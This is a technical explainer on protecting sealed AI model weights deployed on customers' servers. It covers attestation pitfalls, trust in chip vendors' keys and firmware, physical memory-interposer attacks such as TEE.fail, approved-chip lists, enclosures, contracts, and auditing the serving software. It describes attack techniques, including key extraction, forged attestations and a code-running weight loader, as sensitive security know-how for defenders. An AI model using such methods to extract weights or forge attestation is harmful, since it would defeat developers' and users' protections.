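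In *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), Trail of Bits attributes the problems to implementation and deployment rather than to TEEs as such, and expects other deployments to repeat them. Negative testing, in which testers give the system bad input to see whether it refuses, would have revealed many of them. The table lists mistakes that a developer can test for this way before shipping a model.

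| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The service accepts a policy from the caller | A request gets the key by bringing its own lenient policy, properly signed with unknown keys |
| Reference values are stale | A withdrawn image still gets the key, or the service refuses a properly updated server |
| The measurement omits configuration | Someone changes a setting, the measurement stays the same and the key still arrives |
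| The evidence contains no fresh challenge | Evidence saved from an earlier start works again |
| The service believes the firmware's own version number | The key arrives even though the vendor's certificate gives an older version |
| The evidence does not cover the transport key | A second machine gets a readable key by forwarding the server's evidence |
| The service checks processor and GPU separately | A GPU report from another machine passes |
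| The policy accepts any genuine chip | An unregistered server of the same model gets the key |

Configuration left out of the measurement is especially hard to notice because attestation still succeeds. WhatsApp's system, for example, read a file of settings after the hardware had measured the software. A malicious insider at Meta could have used one of those settings to load hostile code, which might have recorded every message. Meta now allows only harmless characters in these settings and blocks dangerous settings by name.

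The auditors found a similar gap in the tables that list the available hardware for the operating system. The hypervisor, the host software that runs virtual machines, supplies these tables, and the measurement did not cover them. A hostile hypervisor could have used them to describe a fake device and give it access to protected memory. At the hospital, the maintenance contractor controls the hypervisor and could try the same attack. Meta fixed the gap with a custom bootloader that checks the tables' signatures, so tampering now changes the measurement.

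Kubernetes creates another version of this problem. Confidential AI draws the protected boundary around a whole Kubernetes node, a machine that may run many separate programs in containers. The hardware measures the node when it starts, before anyone knows which containers will run on it. Two different programs on the same node therefore have the same attestation, and either could fetch the other's key. The company had to add a separate identity for each workload. Its design also denies the key to the approved program if someone starts it with different arguments.

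Trail of Bits rated the lack of a fresh challenge as a high-severity finding. An attacker who broke into a single TEE once could have saved its attestation report and connection keys and used them indefinitely to run a fake server anywhere. Meta now includes a random value from each connection in the report. The service also used to rely on the patch level that the firmware reported, so compromised old firmware could have reported a current one. Trail of Bits also found that the attestation was not bound to Meta's own machines, and Meta has since published the identities of its authorised hosts.

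Stale reference values usually come from poor coordination. If the hospital installs an update before the service has approved the new measurement, the model won't start, so the mistake is obvious. It is harder to notice that the service still accepts an old version with a known flaw. The contractor could restart that version, obtain the key and then exploit the flaw. The developer should approve the new measurement before the update, keep the old one valid for a short time in case the hospital has to revert, and name someone to remove it on a fixed date. Without a date, the old measurement is likely to stay on the list, since nothing stops working while it is there.

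## Judging the chip vendor's keys and firmware

A key-release service can't inspect a server directly, and many of the approved values it relies on come from the companies that made the chips. Attestation can expose a recipient who departs from what the vendor approved, but if the vendor approved a false chip or bad firmware, the evidence will show nothing wrong. Attestation therefore can't confirm that hardware vendors "did the right thing", although *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) presents it as the way to do so.

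The developer and the recipient both rely on the vendor to keep its signing keys secret, certify only genuine chips, write sound firmware, and publish honest lists of what it has approved and withdrawn.

### From the root key to the signed statement

Suppose the bank's server has one Intel processor and one NVIDIA GPU. Intel's TDX reuses the certificates and signing programs of SGX, an older Intel technology that protects a single process. Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation*, part of the manual for a confidential-computing product, describes each key in Intel's chain. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study by IBM Research and Ohio State University, is the best public account for NVIDIA.

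| Key | Who creates it | Where the private half is | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel root | Intel | With Intel | No higher authority; verifiers have to stop accepting it |
| Intel intermediate | Intel | With Intel | Intel |
| Intel processor key | The processor, from a secret unique to the chip | In the processor, but Intel has a copy of the secret | Intel, through a revocation list |
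| Intel attestation key | A signing program in the processor | In that program's protected memory | Intel, by revoking the processor key or declaring the program outdated |
| NVIDIA root | NVIDIA | With NVIDIA | No higher authority; verifiers have to stop accepting it |
| NVIDIA model and provisioner keys | NVIDIA | With NVIDIA | NVIDIA |
| NVIDIA device identity key | NVIDIA, during manufacture | In fuses inside the GPU | NVIDIA, through an online status service |
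| NVIDIA attestation key | The GPU, as it starts | Inside the GPU | NVIDIA, by revoking a certificate or withdrawing the firmware |

The last key in each chain signs the statement that the key-release service receives. In Intel's chain, only a program signed by Intel can use the processor key, so the bank can't write its own program to certify a false attestation key.

Intel's copy of the chip secret is a weak point. Anyone who stole it could work out the processor key and make an ordinary computer sign statements as the bank's server. The key-release service would then send the model's key to that computer, so the thief wouldn't need to decrypt the memory of a running CVM. The stolen secret wouldn't make that possible anyway, because the processor makes a temporary key for each CVM.

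Servers with several processors instead create their own platform root keys and send them to Intel for certification. According to Intel's documentation, Intel stores these keys if the operator registers the server directly, but discards them after deriving what it needs if the server submits them with its request for a certificate. The certificate's CachedKeys field records whether Intel stored the keys. A developer can require this field to be "false", which limits what a later break-in at Intel could expose, but the developer still has to trust that Intel discarded the keys.

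NVIDIA burns the device identity key into the GPU, and a buyer can't check whether anyone kept a copy. The verifier collects the certificates from the GPU and its driver but uses its own copy of the root certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It then queries the status service described in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* to check whether any certificate is no longer valid. A certificate that NVIDIA has put on hold produces a warning in the attestation result, according to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, so the developer should decide in advance whether to reject a GPU with such a warning.

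The keys between the root key and the device matter too. For its switch trays, NVIDIA keeps an intermediate authority at headquarters and further authorities for each factory, which certify devices directly. If it certifies GPUs the same way, an intruder in one factory's systems might be able to certify a false GPU without access to the root key.

### What a dishonest, hacked or compelled vendor could do

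A chip vendor doesn't have the encrypted weights, so it would need help from someone who does, and every recipient has a copy. If a government agency buys a sealed model and its country's courts can give orders to the chip vendor, the agency might be able to obtain both the encrypted weights and the means to decrypt them.

| What the vendor does | What could follow | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
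| Certifies a false device | An ordinary computer receives the model's key | The key-release service, if it accepts only listed chips |
| Signs with a copied chip secret | An imitation of a listed chip receives the key | The key-release service, if it sees one chip apparently running twice |
| Signs altered firmware | The firmware copies weights or prompts out of protected memory | The developer, if it keeps its own list of approved firmware |
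| Reports a revoked device as good | A machine with a stolen key keeps passing | Whoever reported the theft, or a service with its own blocklist |
| Withdraws a sound device | The model won't start | The recipient, at the next restart |

Apart from the last, these are hard to detect. A request from an imitation chip looks much like a restart, and the recipient could keep the real server switched off while the request was made. Altered firmware is also hard to detect because NVIDIA's GPUs run any firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The signature requirement stops the bank's technicians from installing their own version, but it doesn't stop NVIDIA. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, point out that a valid signature doesn't show that firmware is free of flaws. NVIDIA also publishes the list of good measurements, so it could sign a bad version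 and add it to the list. A developer that downloads this list automatically would have no reason to reject that version.

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are not publicly known to have certified a false device or signed firmware to get into a customer's protected memory. But hackers stole files from NVIDIA in 2022, and criminals then used two of its leaked code-signing certificates to make Windows malware look legitimate. Those certificates had nothing to do with attestation, but the theft showed that a break-in at a chip vendor can expose signing keys. Researchers have also extracted attestation keys from Intel chips, using only software in the Foreshadow attack of 2018 and physical access in the later TEE.fail attack.

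The best-known precedent for legal compulsion dates from 2016, when a US court ordered Apple to write and sign software that would weaken the passcode protection on an iPhone. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case after finding another way to unlock the phone, so the courts never settled whether they could force a company to sign such software.

Recovery from a stolen key is worth asking about before buying. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a post on Intel's support forum, Elod asked which recovery methods Intel supports after someone extracts a processor key, how long they take, and when verifiers would start to reject the old key. A developer could ask each vendor the same questions and write the answers into its own release policy.

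### What outsiders could establish about NVIDIA's GPUs

The two studies by IBM Research and Ohio State come closest to an outside inspection of NVIDIA's design. They share most of their experiments. The researchers used a server with an AMD processor and H100 GPUs and controlled the host, as a recipient would.

The researchers could read the source code of NVIDIA's kernel drivers and of nvTrust, its attestation tool. The firmware on the GPU's security processors was closed, as were the CUDA runtime and user-mode driver, which programs use to send work to the GPU. The researchers added logging to the open drivers and swapped in a modified encryption library to observe the closed software's calls to it. They also read the memory that the CPU and GPU share, and compared what they saw with NVIDIA's patents. They still could not establish some basic facts, such as which security processor produces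 attestation reports, because the patents describe one doing so and an NVIDIA talk describes another.

One experiment tested how much of the GPU the host can reach when protection is on. A program read about 4.2 million positions in the GPU's control registers, first with protection off and then with it on. With protection on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, and 1,042 returned some other value. NVIDIA hasn't published a full description of these registers, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the exposed ones are harmless and asked NVIDIA to explain them.

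The rest of the work looked at traffic between the CVM and the GPU. This passes through memory that the host can read, so its safety depends on encryption. The researchers found six paths:

| Path | What they found |
|---|---|
| Driver commands to the GPU's control processor | Encrypted contents, but readable queue data that the host could change to reorder, repeat or skip commands |
| Memory transfers through the control processor | Encrypted contents, but large transfers take visibly longer |
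| Reports of memory faults | Encrypted contents, but the host can see when a fault occurs |
| Management of shared virtual memory | Mostly encrypted, with an unprotected queue used during set-up |
| Commands to erase memory | Signed but readable, with a completion signal that the host could alter |
| CUDA operations, including copying weights and user data | No verdict, because the software is closed |

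None of this exposed weights or prompts. The last row matters most to the developer, though, because the weights reach the GPU that way. The researchers saw the CUDA driver fetch encryption keys meant for these transfers, which fits NVIDIA's account, but they had to speculate about how it protects each kind of data.

Gu and colleagues also changed their assessment of how serious one weakness was. In their 2025 study, they treated interference with the set-up queue as a way to stop the service, since the GPU rejects commands that lack a valid signature. In their 2026 paper, they classed it as a leak and a partial loss of integrity. A buyer who asks NVIDIA about these findings should therefore ask what each one allows an attacker to do, not just how severe it is.

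The researchers reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team. Neither paper records a reply or states which findings NVIDIA accepted or fixed. Newer drivers did have separate keys for memory erasure, including an unused one that the researchers guessed NVIDIA might later use to encrypt the erasure commands.

The experiments covered a single GPU because the test machine didn't support confidential mode across several. On Hopper systems with eight GPUs, traffic between the GPUs is unencrypted, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur, while Blackwell encrypts it. A developer whose model spans several GPUs therefore has good reason to require Blackwell, although these two studies don't show how well its protection works.

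### Flaws in signed firmware, and what patches change

A vendor can also break its promise by mistake. In February 2025, Google researchers disclosed that AMD processors from the Zen 1 to Zen 4 generations would accept microcode that AMD hadn't written. Microcode is the set of internal instructions a processor uses to carry out complex operations, and AMD signs every update to it. To check a signature, the processor reduced the update to a short value with a function called AES-CMAC, which is safe for this purpose only if its key stays secret. AMD had used the same key in all these chips, an example key from a public standard. Anyone who knew it could construct an update that passed the check.

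The attack needed administrator rights on the host but no physical access. In a sealed deployment the recipient has those rights from the first day, so the danger is less remote than it might seem to a cloud customer. Google's demonstration made the processor's random-number instruction return 4 every time, and AMD acknowledged that malicious microcode could defeat a CVM's protection. AMD's fix also let attestation show that a machine had the update. Before that, a developer could have received valid evidence from a server whose owner had changed part of the processor's behaviour.

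*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* cites eight studies of flaws in AMD's SEV-SNP and four in Intel's TDX, all from 2022 or later. Some describe attacks that use malicious interrupts or software-induced faults. Fixing such flaws often takes new firmware or microcode, and each update changes the evidence that the key-release service has to accept.

If Intel releases a security update for the bank's processor and the bank installs it, the processor gets a new key and certificate, because Intel, like AMD, ties both to the patch level. A server with several processors may have to send Intel new registration data before Intel can provide the certificate. The developer must then raise the minimum patch level in its policy.

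A GPU update can involve more people. NVIDIA usually ships firmware for the GPU's control processor with the driver, which is inside the guest image, so the developer has to build a new image with a new hash. NVIDIA also supplies new reference measurements for the GPU. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* lists who is responsible for the guest image and who is responsible for the driver.

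By default, Intel's service provides "standard" patch data, which commonly reflects a security fix only 12 months after Intel discloses the flaw. Developers can easily miss this delay, which could let unpatched servers keep getting a clean result for a year after a flaw becomes public. A verifier can instead ask for "early" data, which usually changes on the day of disclosure. The delay may suit a cloud company with thousands of machines to update, but the recipient of a sealed model could read the disclosure and attack its own server the same day. Early data is therefore the better choice for sealed models, and the contract should say how long the recipient has to patch before the model will no longer start.

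A measurement mismatch can have a harmless cause. Some NVIDIA GPUs can permanently disable a faulty memory channel and keep working. This repair changes the measurements, and according to NVIDIA, drivers older than version 550.127.05 don't account for the change, so attestation fails. An engineer could waste days by assuming an attack, but relaxing the policy to get the model running could let a real attack through. The safe response is to confirm the repair with NVIDIA and update the driver.

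### Depending less on one vendor

The developer can have someone other than the vendor check the evidence. For example, Intel's attestation service can check NVIDIA GPUs with a local program instead of sending the evidence to NVIDIA. That removes one live connection to NVIDIA and the risk that NVIDIA's cloud service returns a false result. But the local program still gets its reference measurements and revocation information from NVIDIA.

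A verifier that kept its own copies of all these data would still depend on the vendor's root key, because it never handles the chip. It receives a file, and a program on an ordinary computer could produce everything in that file except the signature. The signature shows that the sender has a key the vendor certified, or one signed with such a key. If the vendor certified an impostor's key, the impostor's file and a real chip's file would both pass, and even a skilled, independent verifier could not tell them apart.

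A server with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA GPU provides evidence from two vendors, but this makes the developer depend on both companies. Both chips hold readable weights, so a failure in either is enough to leak them, and a broken CVM also undermines the GPU that it configures. Using two vendors reduces the risk only when both vouch for the same fact. For instance, the developer could add a security chip from another company that confirms which server is requesting the key. A forged processor certificate would then be useless on any other machine, although the extra chip couldn't detect what was happening inside the processor.

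Joining such parts securely is still difficult. Nertney and Gilson (2026), two NVIDIA engineers, list it among the challenges they have encountered, along with inconsistent implementations and gaps in the standards for attestation policies. A second vendor may also give little protection against legal compulsion, since Intel, AMD and NVIDIA all have their headquarters in Santa Clara, California.

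A device can also carry a second certificate from someone other than the vendor. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes hardware designs, describes a device that holds certificates from several owners. According to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, one of its network cards accepts customers' certificates alongside NVIDIA's own. For its external root-of-trust chips, which check firmware as a system starts, NVIDIA supports only certificates under its own root. If a server's hardware accepts outside certificates, a developer could inspect and certify the server before shipping it. A fake device certified by the vendor would then fail the developer's check. The developer would still rely on the vendor's hardware to protect the key and measure the firmware correctly.

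Open firmware lets outsiders look for mistakes and hidden functions. Intel has published source code for the module that manages TDX, and AMD has published source code for its SEV firmware. If outsiders can also rebuild the exact file that the vendor signed, they can confirm that the chip runs the published code. But much of the code is still closed. AMD's published code doesn't include the microcode loader, where the 2025 flaw was, and NVIDIA has opened its kernel drivers but not the firmware on its GPUs' security processors. Customers who find a flaw also can't install their own fix, because the chip will run only code that the vendor has signed.

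Independent auditors can examine code that the public can't see. Google's security teams reviewed AMD's security processor in 2022 and Intel's TDX in 2023 with the vendors' cooperation, and CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of CC* evaluated TDX with NVIDIA's H100 on Google Cloud. But an audit covers only the parts and versions examined. The microcode flaw was already in AMD's chips during the 2022 review, which didn't cover the affected part. Before relying on an audit, a developer should compare its scope and firmware versions with the chips and minimum versions in its own release policy.

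## Judging whether the hardware withstands the recipient who holds it

Even a thorough audit of signed firmware reveals little to the developer about what happens when someone opens the case. On the bank's premises, the weights stay secret only if the chips can withstand physical attacks by their owner, which Intel and AMD do not promise.

### Chips designed for a guarded building

*TEE.fail*, the study by Chuang, Seto and colleagues behind the best-known physical attack, points out that server TEEs rely on the machine's operator for physical security, although many people use them to avoid trusting the operator. In a sealed deployment, the operator is the recipient, so any guards work for the party that must not get the weights.

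Intel's older PC processors were better protected against their owners than its current chips are. SGX on those processors encrypted memory so that every write gave a different result. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, credits that design with resisting the attacks described below, but adds that Intel has discontinued it, partly because it was slow. The design also protected at most 512 MB of memory, and Intel wanted to protect up to 1 TB on servers. A large model would not fit in 512 MB, so the older chips are no use for a sealed deployment.

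Current server chips encrypt memory deterministically. The same data at the same address under the same key always produce the same encrypted result, so someone who watches the memory for long enough can learn to recognise values without having the key. In a technical paper from April, Intel (2026) sets out what its memory protection covers:

| Protection of memory | Against software | Against physical attack |
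|---|---|---|
| Keeping contents secret | Yes | Partial |
| Detecting changed contents | Yes | No, or partial in a stronger mode |
| Stopping the reuse of old contents | Yes | No |

"Partial" means that the encryption protects against someone who sees the encrypted memory only once, such as a thief who takes the modules out of a machine, but not against someone who can watch its contents change, as the bank could for years.

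The security researcher HD Moore says in a news article, *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), that companies installing such servers on their own premises may not realise that the vendors exclude physical attacks.

### What TEE.fail found

In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three physical attacks that use an interposer, a device placed between a memory module and the motherboard. WireTap monitored encrypted traffic on older Intel servers with DDR4 memory and recovered keys that an attacker could use to forge SGX attestations. Battering RAM, also on DDR4, interfered with memory addresses to read and change protected memory. TEE.fail, which a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix disclosed on October 28, was the first to work on DDR5, the memory in current servers.

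Earlier work put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000, mostly from second-hand parts, and say that a hobbyist could do the same. That may understate the difficulty, since the researchers are specialists and a hobbyist may lack their skills. But a bank or a government agency could hire someone who has them.

Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attacker also has to control the operating system. That would be difficult for a burglar or a cloud company's cleaner, but a recipient already controls it.

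The researchers extracted the processor key, which certifies a chip's attestation keys, from fully patched Intel machines that Intel's own checks rated "UpToDate". With the key, they could sign any attestation on any computer. One forged attestation contained nonsensical measurements and still verified at Intel's highest trust level, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 review by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual.

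The researchers also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running AI workloads with no protection. They presented another computer's genuine GPU report as their own, so they didn't have to break into a GPU. The usual defence, in which the processor signs the GPU's report, fails if the attacker has the processor's key.

AMD's newest processors were also vulnerable. They have a feature that stops the host's software from seeing even the encrypted contents of a CVM, but an interposer bypasses this feature by reading the memory directly. The researchers extracted signing keys from a program inside a CVM. The result was narrower than on Intel because the keys belonged to the program, not to AMD's attestation system. It still matters for sealed models because the key that decrypts them also passes through the CVM's memory.

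Another experiment shows that when many machines hold the same secret, compromising one of them can be enough to expose it. On Secret Network, a blockchain for private contracts, all the validating machines shared one master key. Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key from one machine's protected memory and used it to obtain the master key, without needing the machine's attestation key. The recipients of a sealed model also all hold the same weights.

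Researchers stole keys in these experiments, but nobody is known to have taken a commercial model's weights this way. When TEE.fail was disclosed, The Hacker News reported that there was no evidence anyone had used it outside the laboratory.

### How one broken machine endangers the rest

A thief with a stolen processor key, like one who had copied a chip secret from Intel, can make an ordinary computer pass attestation and receive the model's key. If the policy accepts any genuine, fully patched chip, the thief can buy a used server of the right type and extract its key in a workshop. The thief can then steal the model with a copy of the encrypted weights from any customer's disk, even if the bank guards its own server perfectly.

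Even without strangers' servers, the risk grows with every sale. Suppose each recipient has a 1% chance of extracting the weights from its machine during the contract, independently of the others. With 50 customers, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, and with 200 customers it is about 87%. The Ritual engineer points out that adding operators helps a system that needs to detect wrong answers, since one honest operator can report them, but harms a system that needs to keep a secret, since any operator can leak it.

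Putting a stolen key on a revocation list prevents later thefts but can't recover weights already taken. Someone must first notice that the key was stolen and report it to the vendor, which may take time to act. The thief may have the weights by then.

### What the vendors replied

Intel says in its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research does not change its position that such attacks are out of scope. In a note on WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel (2025) says it does not plan to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. It advises anyone relying on a machine to understand how well that machine is physically protected.

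AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations for TEE.fail, for the same reason. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the Battering RAM researchers the same answer. NVIDIA also excludes physical attacks from its design for self-hosted models.

The vendors' reply is fair, because Intel published the limits of its memory encryption in 2021, years before anyone exploited them so cheaply, and a cloud company with armed guards can accept those limits. But the reply also means that a developer who relies on these chips for a sealed deployment is using them for something their makers don't support. Because the problem has no CVE, it may also be missing from the automated reports that security teams use to find flaws in their equipment.

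Patching won't remove the weakness either, so it will last as long as the hardware does. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them microcode updates cannot change the memory encryption engine in existing chips. Sakurai considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a robust hardware fix.

Two measures offer partial protection. Intel's stronger memory mode, available on 5th Generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6 processors with performance cores, checks whether anyone has altered the contents of memory. This helps against attacks like Battering RAM, but it doesn't stop an attacker who only watches, as in TEE.fail. Programmers can also mix fresh random values into sensitive data on every write so that the same value looks different each time, though this uses extra memory. A developer could do this in its own serving software, but not in the Intel program that handles the processor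 key.

AMD has made at least one exception to its policy. *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, published by AMD, describes an attack that could let someone with physical access run their own code on the chip's security processor. AMD called the attack out of scope but released fixes in December 2025. A developer should require the fixed versions and shouldn't assume that AMD never fixes attacks it considers out of scope.

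### Newer attacks that leave the case closed

Two attacks from 2026 gave the person running an AMD server similar powers without physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes Fabricked, which exploits flaws in how the processor sets up memory routing at startup. With it, a malicious host could read and write a CVM's memory and forge attestation reports. The researchers said the attack worked every time.

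*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the secret at the root of AMD's attestation from EPYC Milan processors. AMD's chips derive their signing keys from such a secret and the firmware version, so someone who had it could presumably sign as a fully patched machine. The attack reached the secret through the chip's fuses, which hold permanent values, so a patch may block that route but probably can't replace a secret that has already been stolen.

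CVMs are supposed to prevent these attacks, so a developer has a stronger claim to a fix than with TEE.fail. The attacks also make locking the case a weaker defence. A developer choosing an AMD server should ask which processor generations each attack affects, and may do best to exclude Milan from its release policy.

### A certified server from the affected generation

Google sells a sealed version of its Gemini models that runs on only one server configuration. Google Cloud's documentation specifies two Intel Xeon Platinum 8592+ processors with DDR5 memory and eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs. Phoronix's *Intel Launches 5th Gen Xeon Scalable "Emerald Rapids" Server Processors* lists the 8592+ as a 5th Gen Xeon. Intel's notice on TEE.fail lists the 4th and 5th generations and Xeon 6 among the platforms the research covers.

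Google's certified server therefore uses processors from a generation that the researchers successfully attacked. This is not evidence that anyone has taken Gemini's weights. Google also collects the server's identification details from the customer before setting up attestation, which suggests that it knows which machines to expect.

A newer server wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Dell announced that Gemini would also run on its PowerEdge XE9780 servers in the second half of 2026, but Xeon 6 is on Intel's list too. A developer considering new hardware should therefore check the processor's memory encryption.

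### Proof of location

After the attacks, many operators of TEE networks turned to proving where a machine is, since attestation alone does not show this. Flashbots, a company that runs blockchain services in TEEs, designed one protocol for doing so, described in *Mind the Gap*. It adds to the chip's attestation evidence from a security module whose certificate comes from the data centre's operator. If the two sets of evidence match, the verifier knows that the chip is genuine and that a named company is guarding it.

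Even an accurate proof of location doesn't help with a server in the recipient's basement. The developer already knows where the bank keeps the machine and is worried about the people there.

Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement has the same limit. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines it as a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. Intel has begun releasing tools for it. One, announced by Intel forum moderator Benny_Intel, extracts the necessary identifiers from a machine's certificates and attestations.

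In a sealed deployment, the named owner would be the recipient. The endorsement would help by showing that a request came from a customer's machine rather than a stranger's, but it would not rule out tampering by the customer. Intel's generator makes endorsements valid for five years by default. The bank may sell a server after three, so the developer should insist on a shorter period.

Location would matter again if the server stood in someone else's guarded building. Cirrascale, a computing company that supplies Gemini servers, offers to keep them in its own data centres as well as on customers' premises, according to VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026). The developer could then rely on Cirrascale's guards, but the bank would no longer have the records in its own building or be able to pull out the cable itself.

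### Lists of approved processors

The most useful technical defence for on-site use is a list of the individual chips the developer has approved, because it shuts out every other machine. Chuang and colleagues suggest such lists for processors in physically secure places, and Sakurai describes a simple way to maintain one.

An administrator reads the chip's unique identifier from vendor-signed evidence and issues a certificate for it. When a machine asks for a key, the verifier does its usual checks and also confirms that the identifier in the evidence matches an approved certificate. In Sakurai's tests, this added about 5 milliseconds on Intel machines. The method also works with AMD's chips, and the administrator can withdraw a certificate without waiting for the vendor.

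The list blocks a key stolen from a stranger's server because the vendor's certificate ties each key to its chip. A thief who forges a statement with that key must still present the identifier of the chip it came from, and that chip isn't on the list. In the example with 50 customers, the developer would still face the 39% risk from those customers but no additional risk from other servers of that type.

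The list can't protect against a customer who breaks an approved machine. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines and leaves physical security to the organisation, which in a sealed deployment is the recipient.

The developer or the server's manufacturer should read the identifiers before delivery. If recipients report their own, a dishonest one could extract a chip's key before registering it, or register a second server that it keeps in a workshop. If a server has had a previous owner, Intel's factory reset can replace its platform identity, so that endorsements under the old identity no longer match.

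### Enclosures and inspections

Banks already use hardware security modules, small devices in tamper-responding enclosures that store keys and erase them if someone opens or drills the case. A developer could ask for a similar enclosure around a sealed model's server, but it would be harder to build. Google's certified server has eight GPUs and six 2,800-watt power supplies, so it needs a lot of cooling air, and technicians must be able to replace failed parts.

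Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, told VentureBeat that the company's Gemini server shuts down and leaves a marker after any violation of confidential computing, and the customer then has to return it. This is a seller's description, and it doesn't specify which kinds of physical tampering the server detects. An interposer that only reads traffic doesn't change anything in memory, so the processor's own checks may not detect it. The developer should ask whether the case and memory modules have sensors, and whether those sensors still work when the power is off.

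Erasing the model when the case opens isn't enough, because the recipient still has the processor and could extract its attestation key and use it to request the weights again. To prevent this, the key-release authority would also have to require a secret held in the enclosure and destroyed when the case opens, so that the processor's key alone would not unlock the model.

Inspections are simpler to arrange. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of organisations that keeps a register of TEE machines, has people check in person that a particular chip is where its operator says it is. An inspector could do the same at the bank, comparing the chip's identifier with the list and looking for broken seals or unfamiliar parts. But the Ritual engineer estimates that TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes, so a recipient would have plenty of time between yearly visits to attach a device and remove it.

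Continuous surveillance would be better, with the developer's cameras in a locked cage the bank had no key to. Few banks would allow that, and a military agency almost certainly wouldn't. Tamper-resistant chips could eventually make such measures less important. Researchers are working on chips that regenerate their cryptographic keys from tiny variations in the silicon, and probing a chip tends to destroy those variations. The Ritual engineer expects these chips to take years.

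### What a contract can do

With current hardware, a developer should assume that a recipient with a skilled engineer and a modest budget could get the weights if it were willing to break the contract. The recipient's reasons to keep the contract therefore matter as much as the choice of chip. Flashbots notes that the lack of proof of location has caused little trouble in ordinary cloud computing because customers have contracts with providers they can identify and sue.

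A hospital or a regulated bank has a licence and a reputation to lose. A company founded last month may have neither, and a foreign intelligence agency may be beyond the reach of any court the developer can use. The developer would do better to offer such a company or agency access over the internet or a less valuable model.

Even a trustworthy recipient may employ someone untrustworthy, so the contract can require the recipient to have two people present whenever anyone opens the server, record every visit, and promptly report any broken seal. It can also let the developer inspect the machine and stop releasing keys if the recipient refuses an inspection. Damages should reflect the value of the weights to the developer, which may be far more than the recipient pays to use them. However, a large enough claim could bankrupt a small recipient.

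The contract should also cover the server's disposal. If the hospital sells the server while its chips are still on the developer's approved list, the buyer gets approved chips without having signed anything. The hospital should have to tell the developer before the server leaves the building, and the developer should remove the chips from the list the same day.

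## Finding out what the sealed software does with the recipient's data

Inspections and disposal rules are meant to protect the developer from losing its weights. Even if the hospital blocks outgoing traffic from the running server, it still needs to know whether the program keeps copies of its scans and whether the answers are reliable.

### What a matching hash leaves open

When a program is closed, the customer learns from attestation only that "something with this digest is running inside the TEE", as Imamura puts it in *Attestable Audit* (2026). The customer can't build the program to work out the correct hash independently, as they could with open software, so they have to take the hash from the developer.

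Besides exporting data, an approved program may delete less than it appears to. The Agentic AI Foundation article on weight custody warns that a program's own record of having wiped a key doesn't establish that the memory is clear. Likewise, its record of having deleted a patient's scan doesn't establish that the scan is gone.

NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes an unintended leak at the company, which sells access to models that run in TEEs. In November 2026 an attacker used a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that runs the models, to run code on one of NEAR AI's servers. The attacker could then have read the requests that server was processing, including those in confidential mode. The flaw was in the approved program, so comparing hashes would not have revealed it.

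A recipient of a sealed model has one advantage over a cloud customer because the guest image is stored on the recipient's own disks. If the developer has signed the image but not encrypted it, the hospital can compute the hash itself and pay a specialist to reverse-engineer the compiled program. Reverse engineering is slow, and many software licences forbid it, so the hospital should ask for permission in the contract.

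### Opening the software and keeping the weights closed

An expert can read the serving software but would learn very little from reading the weights, which are billions of numbers. A developer can publish the software, or show it to reviewers, and still keep the weights secret.

Imamura describes how this works for an open server with a proprietary model. The hardware measures the server software as usual, then the server hashes the weights and adds the result to the attestation evidence. The customer can trust this hash because it has read the code that computes it. The hospital could therefore confirm that the model reading scans today is the one it tested in the spring, without seeing the weights.

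The split also leaves much less to review. A model turns one list of numbers into another, and the server converts the result to text. The weights can't open a file or a network connection by themselves. To find out where the scans go, a reviewer has to check each place where the software writes to disk, sends network traffic, logs an error or saves memory after a crash, but doesn't have to understand the model.

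This works only if the software treats the weights as data and nothing else. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a weight-update function in SGLang that runs the data it receives as code. NEAR AI had never set the password that should have protected such functions, and a flaw in its proxy let an attacker reach one from outside. In a sealed deployment, the weights file comes from the developer, so a loader like this could run code that no reviewer had seen. The reviewer should confirm that the loader accepts only a format that can't contain code.

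Small files that come with the weights need the same care. One of these, the tokenizer, translates between text and the numbers a model works with. ControlPlane's *Tampered Tokenizers* describes an attack in which an altered tokenizer changes the model's output, but the result still looks normal to the user. These files are usually much less valuable than the weights, so the developer can put them with the open software, where the measurement covers them.

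Cohere, which sells proprietary models, plans to open its software in this way. In September 2026 it told Kerner that it would publish all the serving software for Model Vault, its hosted service, so that independent auditors could check that the software doesn't log, export or leak data. Cohere has already registered the expected measurements with Intel's attestation service, and publishing the code would let outsiders examine what the measured software does. Cohere runs Model Vault itself, but the same split would work on a customer's server.

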